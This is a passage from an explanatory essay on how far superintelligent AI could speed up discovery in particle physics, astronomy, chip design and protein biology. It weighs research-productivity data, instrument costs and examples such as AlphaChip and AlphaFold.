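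The history of the Higgs boson is a reason for caution about how much superintelligent AI would speed up particle physics. Theorists proposed the particle in 1964, and it took 48 years and the LHC to establish that it exists. During that time physicists had many theories about what might lie beyond the Standard Model but lacked the evidence to choose between them. More intelligence would also produce more theories. It would speed up discovery only if one of them made a prediction that existing equipment could test, or explained so much that physicists accepted it without a new machine, for example by accounting for the masses of the known particles. Neither is impossible. *Modern and Future Colliders* cites a consensus that no other instrument can replace high-energy colliders in the search for fundamental laws, but the field has an obvious interest in colliders.

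New ideas about machines have a better record. In 1976 CERN had a 7 km accelerator that fired protons at stationary targets, with a useful collision energy of about 27 GeV. Carlo Rubbia and his colleagues proposed sending antiprotons round the same ring in the opposite direction, and Simon van der Meer had invented a way to gather antiprotons into a beam dense enough to use. Collisions began in 1981 at 540 GeV, twenty times the old energy, without a new ring. Physicists discovered the W and Z bosons there within two years. This is consistent with Rescher's model, since the converted machine was a new level of equipment, but it cost far less than the ring's size would suggest.

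The field badly needs another such step. A physicist who had worked on colliders since 1957 warned in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) that without a transformation in costs "we will price ourselves out of the market". One candidate is plasma acceleration, in which a laser pulse or a bunch of particles passes through ionized gas and creates a wave behind it that accelerates electrons. The electric fields can be a thousand times stronger than those in conventional accelerators. In 2019 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported electrons of 7.8 GeV from a plasma 20 cm long, where a conventional machine would need hundreds of metres. But a beam of 1 TeV would take more than a hundred such stages in a row, and each would have to pass on a dense, narrow beam without wasting too much power.

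Muon colliders are the other main candidate. A muon is about 200 times heavier than an electron, so it radiates over a billion times less energy in the same ring, and unlike a proton, it puts all its energy into the collision. A 10 TeV muon collider could therefore rival a proton collider with several times that energy. But a muon at rest lasts only two millionths of a second on average. Relativity extends this to about a tenth of a second at 5 TeV. Engineers must collect the muons, squeeze them into a beam, accelerate them and collide them before they decay. In 2020, an experiment in Britain showed that the first part of the squeezing works.

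*Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* estimated in 2017 that construction of a muon collider could start in 10 to 20 years, and that plasma colliders would take longer. Neither was ready to build by late 2026, and CERN's fallback options are all conventional colliders. Superintelligent designers could plausibly bring both forward by decades, because much of the remaining work is design and simulation. They would still have to build test machines to check whether real beams behave as calculated, but a plasma stage fits on a laboratory bench, and a team can rebuild it many times in the years it takes to dig a tunnel.

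## Telescopes

Astronomers can't run experiments on stars. They can only record what reaches the Earth, mostly light, so their progress depends heavily on instruments. The largest telescopes have become very expensive, as particle accelerators have, but astronomers have also made some of the biggest discoveries with modest ones.

### From the naked eye to the Webb telescope

In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets by eye to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. That was precise enough for Johannes Kepler to work out that planets move in ellipses. In 1609 Galileo heard of a Dutch device for magnifying distant objects, built his own, and within months had found four moons of Jupiter. Later telescopes took much longer:

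| Telescope | Lens or mirror | Cost at the time | Proposal to first results | Major finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's | about 4 cm | a craftsman's materials | months (1609–10) | moons of Jupiter |
| Hale, California | 5.1 m | about $6 million | 21 years (1928–49) | quasars are billions of light years away (1963) |
| Hubble, in orbit | 2.4 m | about $1.5 billion to build | 44 years (1946–90) | the universe's expansion rate to within about 10% (2001) |
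| James Webb, in space | 6.5 m | about $10 billion | 33 years (1989–2022) | galaxies less than 300 million years after the Big Bang |

The 44 years between Lyman Spitzer's proposal for a space telescope and Hubble's launch are a little misleading, because no one had launched a satellite when he proposed it, and Congress didn't fund one until 1977.

In 2026 prices, the Hale telescope cost about $115 million. Webb cost roughly a hundred times as much, though its mirror has only about a quarter more area. Most of the extra money went on making Webb work in space, where its mirror had to unfold without help and stay at about −230°C. On the ground, large telescopes have become cheaper for their mirror area. The Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, due to start observing around 2030, will have nearly 50 times the Hale's area for about 15 times its inflation-adjusted cost.

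### What limits an observation

Doubling the width of a mirror quadruples the light it collects. The Hale collects about half a million times as much as the pupil of an eye. Longer exposures help too, but the sky glows, and the random noise from that glow averages out only with the square root of the exposure time.

Astronomers measure faintness in magnitudes, and an object one magnitude fainter sends us about 2.5 times less light. Detecting it against the same background takes 2.5 squared, or about 6.3, times the exposure. *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Webb telescope observing in one near-infrared band, where reaching magnitude 31 takes four days and reaching magnitude 32 takes about a month. By the same rule, magnitude 33 would take more than five months. Widening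 the mirror is more effective than lengthening the exposure, because a wider mirror both collects more light and concentrates it into a smaller spot. In space, a mirror 1.6 times as wide would reach one magnitude deeper in the same time.

The size of that spot also sets the finest detail a telescope can show:

θ ≈ 0.25 × λ / D

Here θ is the angle in arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute), λ the wavelength in micrometres and D the mirror's width in metres. For green light, the Hale should resolve about 0.025 arcseconds, but turbulence in the air blurs stars to about one arcsecond. So for decades the Hale showed no finer detail than a good 12 cm amateur telescope. Adaptive optics removes much of this blur by bending a small mirror hundreds of times a second to cancel the distortion. An astronomer proposed it in 1953, but nobody made it work on the night sky until 1989.

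The atmosphere also blocks X-rays, most ultraviolet light and much of the infrared. This matters for the earliest galaxies because the expansion of the universe has stretched their ultraviolet light into the infrared. Light emitted at 0.12 micrometres by a galaxy like the one in Webb's row of the table reaches us at about 1.8 micrometres. Air and warm telescopes glow at these wavelengths, so Webb had to be cold and far from the Earth. Even the best analysis of the Hale's photographs could not have found these galaxies.

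### 51 Pegasi and other cheap discoveries

Better detectors have often helped as much as bigger mirrors. Photographic plates recorded about 1% of the light that fell on them, while the electronic detectors that replaced them from the 1970s record up to 90%. A half-metre telescope with a modern detector therefore records nearly as much light as the Hale did with plates.

In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz, of the Geneva Observatory, discovered the first planet around a Sun-like star, 51 Pegasi. They used a 1.93 m telescope at the Haute-Provence Observatory in France that had been running since 1958. The Hale telescope was older and collected seven times as much light.

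Mayor and Queloz detected the planet indirectly, from shifts in the light of its star, 51 Pegasi. A planet's gravity pulls its star round in a small circle, and as the star moves towards the Earth and away again, its light shifts to slightly shorter and then slightly longer wavelengths. The fractional shift equals the star's speed divided by the speed of light. 51 Pegasi moves at about 59 metres per second, so its light shifts by one part in five million, far less than the width of any line in its spectrum.

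Their new spectrograph, ELODIE, overcame this by measuring about 5,000 lines at once, and a computer compared them with a template. Averaging 5,000 independent measurements reduces random error by a factor of about 70. The resulting precision of about 13 metres per second was enough to show the star's speed rising and falling every 4.2 days. From this they calculated that the planet had at least half of Jupiter's mass and orbited its star at about a twentieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

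Otto Struve had suggested such a search in 1952, and calculated that the best spectrographs of the time might just detect a planet like Jupiter in a one-day orbit. Few astronomers expected such a short orbit, since Jupiter takes 12 years to go round the Sun. Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler had been recording the speeds of stars in California since 1987. After the announcement, they searched their existing data and soon found two more planets.

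Further progress with this method then became harder. The Earth moves the Sun at only 9 centimetres per second, more than 600 times slower than 51 Pegasi's planet moves its star. Astronomers now have spectrographs precise to well under a metre per second, some on 8 m telescopes, but the churning surfaces of stars hide signals as small as the Earth's.

A newer example is the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which NASA launched on 30 August 2026. Popular Science's *NASA's Nancy Grace Roman space telescope launches* reports that its mirror is about the same size as Hubble's but its field of view is about 100 times wider. NASA expects it to survey the sky a thousand times faster than Hubble. Dnews' *NASA*, a Greek news report, puts the cost at about $4 billion, close to Hubble's construction cost after inflation. The same money therefore now buys about a thousand times as much wide surveying,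 but Roman has little advantage over Hubble for studying one faint galaxy.

These cases count against the claim that difficulty must rise exponentially across a whole science. Difficulty tends to rise steeply within a single method, as the exposure times show, but a new method has its own easy discoveries and doesn't have to cost more than the old one. Rescher expected each new level of equipment to be more expensive than the last, but a spectrograph on a 37-year-old telescope was cheap.

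It's unclear how often new methods make discoveries in astronomy easier, because people remember the successful methods and nobody keeps a list of the ones that found nothing. Several of the successes also relied on electronics and computers that other industries had paid for. Still, if the difficulty of making discoveries depends on how often someone invents a better method, a superintelligence could affect it a lot.

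### What AI had added by late 2026

So far AI has mostly helped astronomers get more out of telescopes they already have. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (2025), David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a neural network called AnomalyMatch to search Hubble's archive for unusual objects. They began with three example images and expanded the set to 1,400 by correcting the network's guesses. The network then ranked 99.6 million small images in two and a half days. The 5,000 highest-ranked images contained 1,339 separate objects, including 629 merging galaxies and 140 possible gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it. Eighty-six of the possible lenses were new.

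ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, over 800 of them previously undocumented. Those figures appear to include 163 objects that O'Ryan and Gómez classified as ordinary galaxies. Without them, the totals are a little under 1,200 and about 750. The search also found no new examples of its original target, discs of dust around young stars seen edge-on, partly because Hubble has seldom photographed such discs through the filter O'Ryan and Gómez used.

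Guo and colleagues trained a network, ASTERIS, to reveal fainter objects in Webb's images by removing some of the noise, which follows patterns that repeat across neighbouring pixels and exposures. In tests with artificial stars, ASTERIS detected stars one magnitude fainter than ordinary stacking of exposures could. Ordinary stacking would need about six times the observing time to match that. In another test, a stack of 168 exposures of a crowded field showed 168 sources. With only eight exposures, ordinary processing found 50 of those sources and ASTERIS found 93.

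In one of Webb's deepest fields, ASTERIS found 162 candidate galaxies from the first 550 million years or so after the Big Bang, about three times as many as before. Most still need confirmation from spectra, and a network trained on what faint galaxies usually look like could produce false ones. The gain is also hard to repeat. After the software removes the predictable noise, the noise from photons arriving at random remains, and Webb's whole mirror receives only about one photon every ten seconds from a magnitude 31 galaxy in the band mentioned earlier.

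Survey telescopes, by contrast, collect too much data. They photograph the same sky repeatedly and flag anything that changes, but many of the flags are camera faults. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave 15 annotated examples from each of three surveys to Google's Gemini. It then separated real events from faults with an average accuracy of 93% and explained each decision in words. Specialised networks often exceed 98% and take milliseconds, but they need far more training examples.

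The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should produce about 10 million alerts a night, so an error rate of 7% would mean roughly 700,000 wrong labels. Stoppa and colleagues also considered Gemini too slow and expensive for the job, at several seconds per image and thousands of dollars a night. They used a model from 2024, so these limits are probably temporary. Overconfidence may be harder to fix. In one example from *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of AI models on similar alerts, a later Gemini model gave the same wrong answer on a second attempt but rated its own reasoning higher.

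AI can also improve the instruments directly. The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, by measuring mirror movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. The system that holds the mirrors steady adds noise. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation and ran it on the most difficult control loop at LIGO's Louisiana site. The controller cut control noise more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz, where lower noise could allow earlier warning of colliding neutron stars. It ran for only a short time on one loop, so the test showed that the method works but did not yet increase the distance at which LIGO can detect events.

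Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *On-sky demonstration of reinforcement learning for adaptive optics control*, using the 1.52 m telescope at Haute-Provence where adaptive optics first worked in 1989. Their controller learned the telescope's vibrations during observations and beat the standard controller in every test, even though their unoptimised software skipped about 5% of the corrections.

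### The next large space telescope

NASA's next flagship after Roman is the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which would photograph Earth-like planets around other stars and look for signs of life in their atmospheres. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended a telescope with a mirror about 6 m wide, an estimated cost of $11 billion and a launch in the first half of the 2040s. NASA still called the observatory a concept when Roman launched. An instrument on Roman will test some of the technology by blocking out starlight to photograph planets like Jupiter.

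A superintelligence could shorten this schedule, because much of the next decade will be spent on design and on working out how to block starlight well enough. Better engineers would also make fewer mistakes. A review in 2018 found that human errors on Webb, such as using the wrong solvent on thruster valves, had delayed it by about a year and a half and cost about $600 million. But the new telescope would still need money and a mirror, and it would need long tests on the ground because nobody can easily repair it after launch.

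Some observations would take years even if the telescope were ready tomorrow. A planet like the Earth takes a year to orbit its star, so tracking a few orbits takes several years. Nobody has seen a supernova in our galaxy with the naked eye since 1604, and greater intelligence would not make the next one happen sooner.

### How much can be inferred from little data

A superintelligence might need far fewer observations than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, makes the best-known case for this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The people, who have an average IQ of 140, receive about four million bits, wait ten years for the next batch, and work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first three batches.

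Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts a limit, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But at that rate 20 bits could single out one theory among a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

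The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that almost none of those bits are relevant to gravity. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than their mutual attraction does. (titotal gives an even smaller distance because of an arithmetical slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an enormous unseen mass below the picture. A force that pulls things downwards would fit the frames just as well.

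General relativity is much harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion, and a webcam can locate the apple only to perhaps one part in a few thousand. Astronomers confirmed the theory using generations of telescope measurements of Mercury's orbit and photographs, taken during an eclipse, that showed starlight bending as it passed the Sun.

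The two writers disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would think of general relativity, and a mind that tries every simple set of equations probably would. titotal argues that the AI would have no reason to believe the theory, and this seems right. It would lack the evidence to choose between theories, as particle physicists do with their many theories beyond the Standard Model. titotal also accepts that an AI with all the evidence people had would have found the laws of physics far faster than they did.

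The history of astronomy gives some idea of how much faster a superintelligence could make discoveries. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein explained why in 1915, so the most important clue had been in print for 56 years. Galileo drew Neptune in his notebook in 1612 but took it for a star, more than two centuries before anyone recognised it as a planet. Marcy and Butler had data containing signs of two planets on their computers before they looked for them. A superintelligence could make discoveries like these as soon as it read the archives, and today's archives, which are far larger than Galileo's notebooks, probably hold many more.

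A superintelligent AI could not make discoveries that depend on data no instrument has recorded. An Earth-like planet is about ten billion times fainter than a star like the Sun, and no telescope has yet separated the light of such a planet from that of its star. If a planet around a nearby star has oxygen in its air, the evidence is in light that no instrument has recorded yet. A superintelligence could calculate which planets are most likely to have oxygen and design a better telescope to check, but it would still have to wait for someone to build the telescope and point it at them.

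## Computer chips

It's easier to measure how much harder research has become in chips than in physics or astronomy, because chip engineers have an agreed unit of progress. A chip is a piece of silicon covered with tiny switches called transistors, and fitting more of them into the same area generally provides more computing for the money. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and this version of "Moore's law" roughly held for about four decades. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and by 2014 its largest had more than five billion.

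### How to count research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses Moore's law to argue that progress does get harder. It compares the steady growth in transistors, which on its own looks like evidence against that claim, with the amount of research behind it.

They measure progress by the yearly growth rate of chip density. Doubling every two years means growing about 35% a year, compounded continuously, and they treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

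To measure research effort, the economists added up the research and development (R&D) budgets of dozens of companies that made chips or chipmaking equipment. Some of these companies also made other things, so the economists used the share of each company's patents that dealt with semiconductors to estimate how much of its budget to include. They then divided each year's total by what a highly educated worker earned that year. If such a worker earned $100,000, a budget of $1 billion would count as 10,000 researchers. This removes the effect of rising pay and converts spending on laboratory equipment and test chips into an equivalent number of researchers.

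By this count, research effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level. Chip density was still doubling every two years, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to its growth. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues did the same for several crops and for the US economy as a whole. For the economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had roughly halved, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They also estimated the difficulty parameter, β, on the assumption that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work:

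| Field | Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| US farming, 1970–2007 | total factor productivity | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | yield | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | total factor productivity | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | yield | 7.3% | 6.3 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | yield | 6.1% | 6.8 |
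| Maize, 1969–2009 | yield | 9.9% | 7.2 |

The figures for individual crops depend a lot on what counts as research. Those in the table cover only research on better seeds. If research on protecting crops is included, β for maize drops to 4.5, and cotton becomes an exception to the overall pattern because its research grew slightly more productive.

For medicine, the economists compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications on each disease. In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006 the figure was just over one. They gave no β for medicine because years of life saved is not a level that grows by some percentage each year. Their measure is fairly crude, since death rates from cancer depend on smoking and screening as well as on research.

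### Falling productivity and a low β

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the US economy, yet β for chips is about a sixteenth as large. The two numbers measure different things. The yearly fall depends on how fast the field moves, whereas β measures how much harder the work becomes for a given amount of progress. If progress is steady and λ is 1, the relation is simply

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of the technology

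For chips this is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.19. For the economy it is 5.1% divided by about 1.6%, or about 3.

Density doubled between 21 and 22 times in those 43 years, increasing by a factor of about three million. Each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before, but over so many doublings the increases compounded to a factor of 18. A single doubling of the economy's productivity multiplies the researchers needed by more than eight, and a single doubling of maize yields multiplies them by nearly 150. The chip industry is the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but difficulty has risen less there, for the progress made, than in any other field in the table.

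### Percentages or absolute numbers

All this assumes that a given percentage gain is the same amount of progress whenever it happens. In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex), Scott Alexander asks whether that is fair, since the number of transistors on a chip and the number of researchers both grew exponentially. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added to a chip each year, research productivity would have risen about 170,000-fold instead of falling.

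Many people at a conference Alexander attended asked Michael Webb, one of the four economists, the same question. He replied that discoveries bring percentage improvements. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets engineers fit about 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This is convincing for chips, where many improvements shrink everything in proportion, but less obvious elsewhere. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether this should be the benchmark, and adds that it's no surprise if innovations do less for people's well-being now that they are so much richer.

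The choice matters less than it seems for predicting what extra researchers would achieve. A β of 0.2 is compatible with both descriptions, because absolute gains get harder only when β is above 1. With soybeans, the typical researcher added less to the harvest by either measure, because yields grew by about 1% a year, or roughly 50% in forty years, while research effort rose at least sixfold.

### Is steady growth the normal case?

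Alexander's main objection is that nobody should have expected a different result. If growth rose in proportion to the number of researchers, US economic growth would have risen from 2% a year in 1930 to about 50% today, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million by 2018. Experimental psychology began with perhaps ten people around Wilhelm Wundt and now has about a hundred thousand, but they don't produce ten thousand times as many insights worth a page in a textbook. Marathon records have not fallen any faster either, although the number of local marathons has grown from two in 1900 to more than 800 now.

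He concludes that steady growth from exponentially growing inputs should be the default assumption. He also thinks the only explanation that works across so many fields and centuries is that people make the easy discoveries first. The long postdocs, grant applications and clueless funders that other participants at the conference blamed can't explain why modern Western countries don't produce a thousand times as many great discoveries as ancient Greece.

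These examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but we can't learn much from them about how far above, which is what matters for a superintelligent workforce. A field with a β of 0.2 and one with a β of 7 can both grow steadily if research effort rises at the right rate.

The chip industry also had its own reason for growing steadily. From the 1990s, companies published joint roadmaps that set targets for transistor size up to 15 years ahead, and any manufacturer that fell behind lost customers. The companies had more or less fixed the pace in advance, and they hired as many researchers as they needed to keep to it. This explains why growth stayed so constant while effort rose, but it also means nobody learned what would have happened if effort had suddenly risen a hundredfold.

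### Whether ideas are the problem

Maxwell Tabarrok accepts the data but disputes the explanation. In *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, he compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel each year without accelerating faster. The engine might get less out of each gallon at high speed, as Bloom and colleagues assume, but the car might also be going uphill or need repairs. In Bloom and colleagues' model, growth depends on how much extra researchers contribute, how much harder ideas become (β), and how much each idea adds to output. Infinitely many combinations of these three fit the same data. They fixed the first and third, so β had to account for the whole decline.

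Tabarrok is right about this. With a λ of 0.5 instead of 1, the chip data imply a β of about 0.1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods, warns that estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable when data are poor, models are wrongly specified, or inputs rise in step with outputs. Chips are an extreme case of the last problem, since both density and research effort rose along smooth curves for decades.

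But the ratio of λ to β is about 5 in either case, because density grew about five times as fast as research effort. Whether feedback can make progress accelerate depends on that ratio, so Tabarrok's objection matters less here than it might seem to.

λ could also be low for a reason that would not apply to AI. One suggestion at Alexander's conference was that only the best few researchers in a field make progress and that they are already in it, so expansion adds people who achieve little. If so, counting heads badly understates what a superintelligent workforce could do, because every copy could be as good as the best.

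Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets. If farmers don't buy better seeds, yields stagnate even if the research is good, and a method that infers ideas from yields will miss the new ideas. The article relies mainly on work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents directly. The average US firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending was 50% higher than in 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of R&D. Yet the stock market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk combines this with evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share, and concludes that it has become harder for good ideas to reach customers.

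This could explain part of the decline for the whole economy. It can't explain the decline for chips, because manufacturers sold the denser chips on schedule for forty years. Patents are also an awkward measure of ideas in this industry. The economists Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that US chip companies roughly doubled their patents per R&D dollar in the decade after 1982, when courts became friendlier to patent owners. The companies mostly wanted patents to bargain with if a rival sued them. Even if each dollar still buys as many real ideas, each idea may improve the product by a smaller percentage, which would produce the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured.

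### Chips that help to design chips

Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first processor largely by hand. Later chips had far too many transistors for that, so engineers wrote programs to place the components, route the wires between them and simulate the result. Each generation of chips ran these programs faster, which helped engineers produce the next. An intelligence explosion depends on this kind of feedback, which has been running in chip design for about fifty years without causing one.

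One reason is that designing a chip took more computing as computers got faster. A chip with twice as many transistors takes at least twice as much computing to lay out and check, so a computer twice as fast needs about the same time as before. The other reason is that computers did only part of the work. If engineers spend a fifth of a project on decisions that software can't make, even infinitely fast computers would make the project only five times faster. Companies still had to hire more engineers, and could expand that workforce by only about 7% a year.

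Full automation would remove this limit. If AI systems did all the research and ran on the chips they designed, doubling the chips' performance would double the workforce, but the next doubling would take only 14% more work. The returns to research effort, *r*, would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Diminishing returns this mild would barely slow Chalmers's speed explosion. The doublings would take 24 months, then about 14, 8, 4.5 and so on, and the infinite series would total about 4.7 years instead of four.

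An *r* of 5 is probably too high, because the measured β includes the help that engineers got from better computers. If research effort is a weighted product of human work and computing power, with a 30% weight on computing, then β would have been about 0.43 without the help from computers, and *r* after full automation would be about 2.3. In this model, *r* stays above 1 whatever the weight on computing.

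The larger problem is that a superintelligence would multiply only one part of research effort, the thinking. The equation fits a period in which thinking, test equipment and factories all grew together, and R&D budgets paid for test wafers as well as salaries. If effort rose a hundredfold overnight and λ were 1, the equation would predict density doubling every week at first. But a silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers cut chips, takes about three months to pass through a modern factory, so engineers would wait months to see the results of the first week's work.

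### AI in chip design

The best-known and most disputed claim about AI in chip design comes from a 2021 paper in *Nature* by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google. They reported that a program, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those human experts took months to produce. The program placed one block at a time and learned from a score based on the length and crowding of the wires. Google has since used it for several generations of its own AI chips.

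A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that it lost to a commercial tool and, in many tests, to simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked for the software company Synopsys, accused the Google team of leaving out essential data and making unfair comparisons. Google replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the program on other chips and had given it far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and, in 2024, let the paper stand with an addendum.

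Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, because Google's comparison used its own confidential chip designs. Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts, which shows that the layouts are good enough to use, but another tool might have done as well. Placing the blocks is also only one step in a long process, so even if Google's claims are entirely correct, they would not mean that AI could design chips by itself.

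Other results are smaller and less disputed, but they also come from companies that use the tools. Nvidia reported in 2022 that AI had designed addition circuits that were up to 25% smaller at the same speed, and that its latest processor contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. In 2025 Google said that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and that engineers would remove them from a future chip. Investors expect much more. In January 2026 they valued Ricursive Intelligence at $4 billion, about two months after Goldie and Mirhoseini launched it to automate chip design.

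Finding errors may be a better use of AI than arranging blocks. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects produced a chip that worked as intended at the first attempt. Each failure can delay a project by months while the factory makes a corrected version. An AI system that found the mistakes beforehand would save manufacturing time too.

Better design can also bring large gains without new manufacturing technology. Google's first chip for running neural networks went into service in 2015, about 15 months after the project began. In Google's tests on its own tasks, the chip was 15 to 30 times as fast as ordinary processors of the time, although it was made with a manufacturing process no newer than theirs. The engineers had left out features that neural networks don't need and used less precise arithmetic. A superintelligence could probably find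 more gains of this kind, but designers can remove each unneeded feature only once.

### Factories and light

Making transistors smaller is mostly a manufacturing problem. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest detail they can print depends on the light's wavelength divided by the width of the optics. For years the best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The most advanced now use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 drops of molten tin every second.

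ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, spent more than 6 billion euros over 17 years developing them, and the first commercial chips that needed them appeared in 2019. Its newest model costs nearly $400 million. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion and takes years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, began work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

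Superintelligent engineers might have avoided many of the mistakes made in those 17 years, and better simulations could replace some of the test wafers. But the engineers would still have to build the machines, install them and learn from the first faulty chips. Suppose that research for each new generation took no time, but installing the equipment and getting it to work took a year. Density would then double every year instead of every two, so after ten years chips would be about a thousand times denser instead of 32 times.

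Shrinking transistors alone could not deliver all of that. The narrowest wires on the most advanced chips are roughly 10 nanometres wide, despite marketing names such as "2 nanometre". A thousandfold increase in density on a flat chip would require wires about 0.3 nanometres wide, not much more than the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. Engineers can instead stack transistors in layers, as they already do in memory chips, but each layer adds manufacturing steps, and the inner layers of a processor are hard to cool.

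## Protein structures and new drugs

Biology has one of the clearest examples of AI completing a difficult research step with very little work. Proteins carry out most tasks in living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. The shape matters for medicine because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but until recently, finding the shape took months or years in a laboratory.

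### Solving a structure by experiment

Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and published its structure in 1960. He used X-ray crystallography, which is still the most common method for determining protein structures. Researchers first purify the protein and grow it into a crystal, which can take many attempts. The crystal holds many copies of the protein lined up in the same direction, so together they scatter X-rays strongly enough to measure. The X-rays usually come from a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons give off X-rays.

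The scattered X-rays form a pattern of spots, which researchers use to work out the protein's shape. The detector records how bright each spot is but not how the waves lined up when they arrived, so the pattern alone isn't enough. Most crystallographers estimate the missing information with molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess.

Cryo-electron microscopy can determine a protein's structure without a crystal. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, take a huge number of faint images with an electron microscope, and combine them with a computer. The microscopes cost millions of dollars.

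The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that solving a single protein structure by experiment costs around $100,000 or more. Experimenters have solved about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

### How AlphaFold avoids the experiment

Nobody can find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A chain of 100 amino acids could fold in about 10⁴⁷ ways, and a computer checking ten trillion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

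AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts protein structures using evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. AlphaFold collects related sequences from other organisms, and its neural network uses these patterns to estimate which amino acids are close together. It then builds a three-dimensional structure that fits those estimates and feeds the result back into the network several times to refine it. It also gives a confidence score for the position of each amino acid.

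A contest called CASP has tested such programs every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The score roughly measures the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and the judges treat a score of 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had more than 200 million online a year later, covering almost every known protein.

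The predictions are good but not perfect. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experiments, in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached.

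DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters have deposited their structures since the 1970s. At $100,000 each, the 130,000 structures would cost about $13 billion to reproduce. The shortcut depended on half a century of experiments with crystals and synchrotrons. A superintelligence in 1976 would have found about a dozen structures in the archive and had to work out folding from physics. That may be possible, but nobody has done it with comparable accuracy.

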